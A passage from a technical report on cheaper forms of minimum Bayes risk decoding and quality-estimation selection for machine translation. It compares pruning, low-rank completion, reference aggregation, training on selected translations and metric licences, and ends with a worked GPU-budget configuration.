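3. Drop every candidate that does so in 1% of the draws or fewer.
4. Double the number of pseudo-references and repeat, stopping at 256 or when one candidate is left.

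For German to English, this cut the number of calls from 65,082 to 3,831, more than half of which came in the first round. Total time fell less sharply, from 398 to 211 seconds per 100 sentences, because the system still had to generate and encode the texts.

The pruned and full versions of MBR decoding chose the same translation 85% of the time. Where they differed, bilingual readers gave 125 ratings, preferring the full version in 48 and the pruned version in 42, with 35 ties. This is human evidence that pruning preserves the choice full MBR decoding would have made, but not that it protects against errors, since an error that wins under the full procedure will usually win under the pruned one.

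**Low-rank completion** computes a random part of the score table and estimates the rest. Trabelsi and colleagues look for two thin tables whose product matches the known scores, adjusting each in turn while holding the other fixed, and use the product to fill in the missing scores. Like SVD-MBR, this relies on a few simple patterns accounting for most of the table. They found that the first pattern was on average more than 20 times as strong as the second. That figure exaggerates how simple the table is, because scores that are all fairly high produce a strong first pattern even if that pattern does little to distinguish better candidates from worse ones.

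With 128 candidates, computing one score in 16 takes 1,024 calls. For German to English, this left COMET, the off-target metric, at 80.0 and lowered MetricX, the utility metric, from 73.5 to 73.4. Trabelsi and colleagues also had professional translators rate a small English-to-German sample, comparing completion with two simpler methods that use the same number of calls. In this table, higher is better for both MetricX and COMET. The MQM scores cover only the 65 texts on which all four methods disagreed.

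| Method | Metric calls | MetricX | COMET | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MBR, 256 candidates | 65,536 | 77.15 | 83.33 | 1.17 |
| Low-rank completion | 4,096 | 76.95 | 83.51 | 1.37 |
| 64 candidates and 64 pseudo-references | 4,096 | 76.79 | 83.59 | 1.57 |
| 256 candidates and 16 pseudo-references | 4,096 | 76.75 | 83.11 | 1.75 |

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that completion acts as a form of regularization, because the MetricX score falls slightly while the COMET score holds up. The human ratings don't support this. Raters put the four methods in the same order as the MetricX scores, with full MBR decoding first, whereas COMET scores were higher for the smaller pool. The sample is too small to be conclusive, and without a greedy baseline, it can't show whether any of the methods improved on ordinary output.

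Automatic scores from Soetedjo and colleagues also suggest that completion does not stop exploitation of the metric. With BLEURT as the utility metric, BLEU fell by 1.38 points under full MBR decoding and by 1.40 under completion. With COMET, it fell by 0.50 and 0.87 points, respectively.

**Reference aggregation** scores each candidate once against an average of the pseudo-references, so a pool of 128 needs 128 scores. Vamvas and Sennrich (2024), in *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation*, average the pseudo-references' COMET embeddings. They also test a two-step version that uses the average to pick the best 20 candidates and then compares those with every pseudo-reference, which would take 128 + 20 × 128 = 2,688 scores for the same pool.

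Their main experiment used 1,024 samples and four language directions. Higher is better for all three metrics.

| Method | Scoring time per sentence | COMET (utility metric) | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | – | 84.3 | 73.2 | 58.6 |
| Full MBR | 23.1 s | 87.1 | 74.9 | 57.3 |
| Aggregation | 1.1 s | 86.8 | 74.7 | 57.7 |
| Aggregation, then full MBR on 20 | 1.5 s | 87.0 | 74.9 | 57.4 |

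Aggregation slightly reduced both the COMET gain and the chrF loss, as one would expect from slightly weaker optimization. BLEURT also fell, so there is no sign that aggregation specifically removed exploitation, and no human raters judged the output. The method also requires a metric that encodes references separately. Vamvas and Sennrich leave open whether it could work for BLEURT.

All three approximations imitate MBR decoding with a single metric, which didn't beat greedy decoding in Kovacs and colleagues' human evaluation. The approximations may be most useful for reducing the compute an ensemble needs. Computing one in 16 of the scores in each of four metrics' tables, and estimating the rest, would take 4,096 calls, about as many as the filtered ensemble takes. But the filtered ensemble already has good human ratings, and an ensemble of completed tables would need its own evaluation.

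### Training on selected translations

A developer can also run the compute-heavy selection once, on a training set, and train the model to produce the selected translations directly. After that, the model only has to translate each sentence once, in the ordinary way.

*MBR and QE Finetuning* (2023) reports experiments with this approach on English to German and English to Japanese translation. The source texts in the first phase also had human translations, so training on selected outputs could be compared directly with training on human references. The second phase used a larger collection of untranslated web text, with translations selected from the model's own samples. In the third phase, the selected translations came from another model, PaLM-2 Bison. Nine professional translators rated translation quality using MQM.

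Such ratings can show whether training on selected translations improves a model, but not whether the model keeps a particular safeguard. Selection with an ensemble rejects a bad translation each time it appears. A model trained on the ensemble's choices has no such step, so it can still produce a translation with the wrong hour that the ensemble would have rejected. TranslateGemma was trained on data chosen by QE selection and then with reinforcement learning, so its mixed results in human evaluation can't isolate the effect of the selected data.

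Because training can turn an occasional error into a frequent one, selection for training data needs at least as much protection as selection in daily use. The developer should have raters compare the trained model with both the original model and the full selection procedure. Keeping the language and length checks on the final output takes almost no compute.

### Licences

Kovacs and colleagues list XCOMET and the 2023 versions of CometKiwi among the metrics that don't allow commercial use. The two largest of these, XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi23-XXL, were also the only metrics in the study that needed a GPU with 80 GB of memory. The metrics they list as allowing commercial use include MetricX, MetricX-QE, COMET22, BLEURT, YiSi and the lexical metrics.

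The lists are inconsistent about CometKiwi22, which appears among the commercially usable metrics but not among the commercially usable QE metrics. A company can avoid the question of whether it may use CometKiwi22 by choosing the filtered ensemble or the one without lexical metrics, since neither includes it. It should still check the current licence of every metric it uses, including whether the terms cover training data selected with that metric.

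### A worked configuration

Suppose a company translates 50,000 English sentences a month into German with a budget of 300 GPU-hours, or 21.6 seconds per sentence. The team measures 0.1 seconds to generate a candidate, about the average in Chen and colleagues' tests, and 2 milliseconds for a metric call. The table shows four ways to use the budget. The last column has the English-to-German human ratings from Kovacs and colleagues' study, which used 128 candidates throughout. Greedy decoding scored 2.22 in the same ratings.

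| Method | Candidates affordable | Metric calls | Seconds | MQM with 128 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QE reranking with MetricX-QE | 211 | 211 | 21.5 | 2.32 |
| MBR with MetricX | 81 | 6,561 | 21.2 | 2.38 |
| Five-metric ensemble, no filter | 45 | 8,145 | 20.8 | 1.83 |
| MetricX-QE filter to 32, then four metrics | 128 | 4,224 | 21.2 | 1.69 |

The largest pool is a poor use of the compute budget, because QE reranking didn't beat greedy decoding in that study. The team chooses the filtered ensemble because it fits the budget at the same size that raters tested, and it was significantly better than greedy decoding for this language pair. It will use less compute than the table suggests, because COMET can reuse its embeddings.

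The full procedure combines tested choices with untested ones.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Draw 128 candidates with epsilon sampling at 0.02 and temperature 1 | Human ratings favour this sampling method, but with older models and larger pools |
| Reject candidates in the wrong language or of implausible length | Judgement |
| Keep the 32 best by MetricX-QE | Human ratings for the whole ensemble; only automatic scores for other cut-offs |
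| Rank these by MetricX, COMET22, BLEURT and YiSi, using each other as pseudo-references | Human ratings for this set of metrics |
| Leave out a likelihood term and an uncertainty penalty | Judgement, since neither has human ratings in this combination |
| Use the greedy translation if no candidate passes the checks | Judgement |

The company's base model and texts differ from those in the study, so the team should have raters compare the result with greedy output before relying on it.

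Training is the obvious alternative if 21 seconds per sentence is too slow. Running this selection on 100,000 training sentences would take about 590 GPU-hours, or two months' budget, plus the training itself. After training, translation would take 0.1 seconds per sentence, or less than two GPU-hours for the monthly work.

If the company halved the budget instead, generating 128 candidates alone would exceed it. The team could generate 64, keep 16 and apply the same four metrics, which would take 1,088 calls and 8.6 seconds. This setup is a judgement call, because raters haven't tested it.
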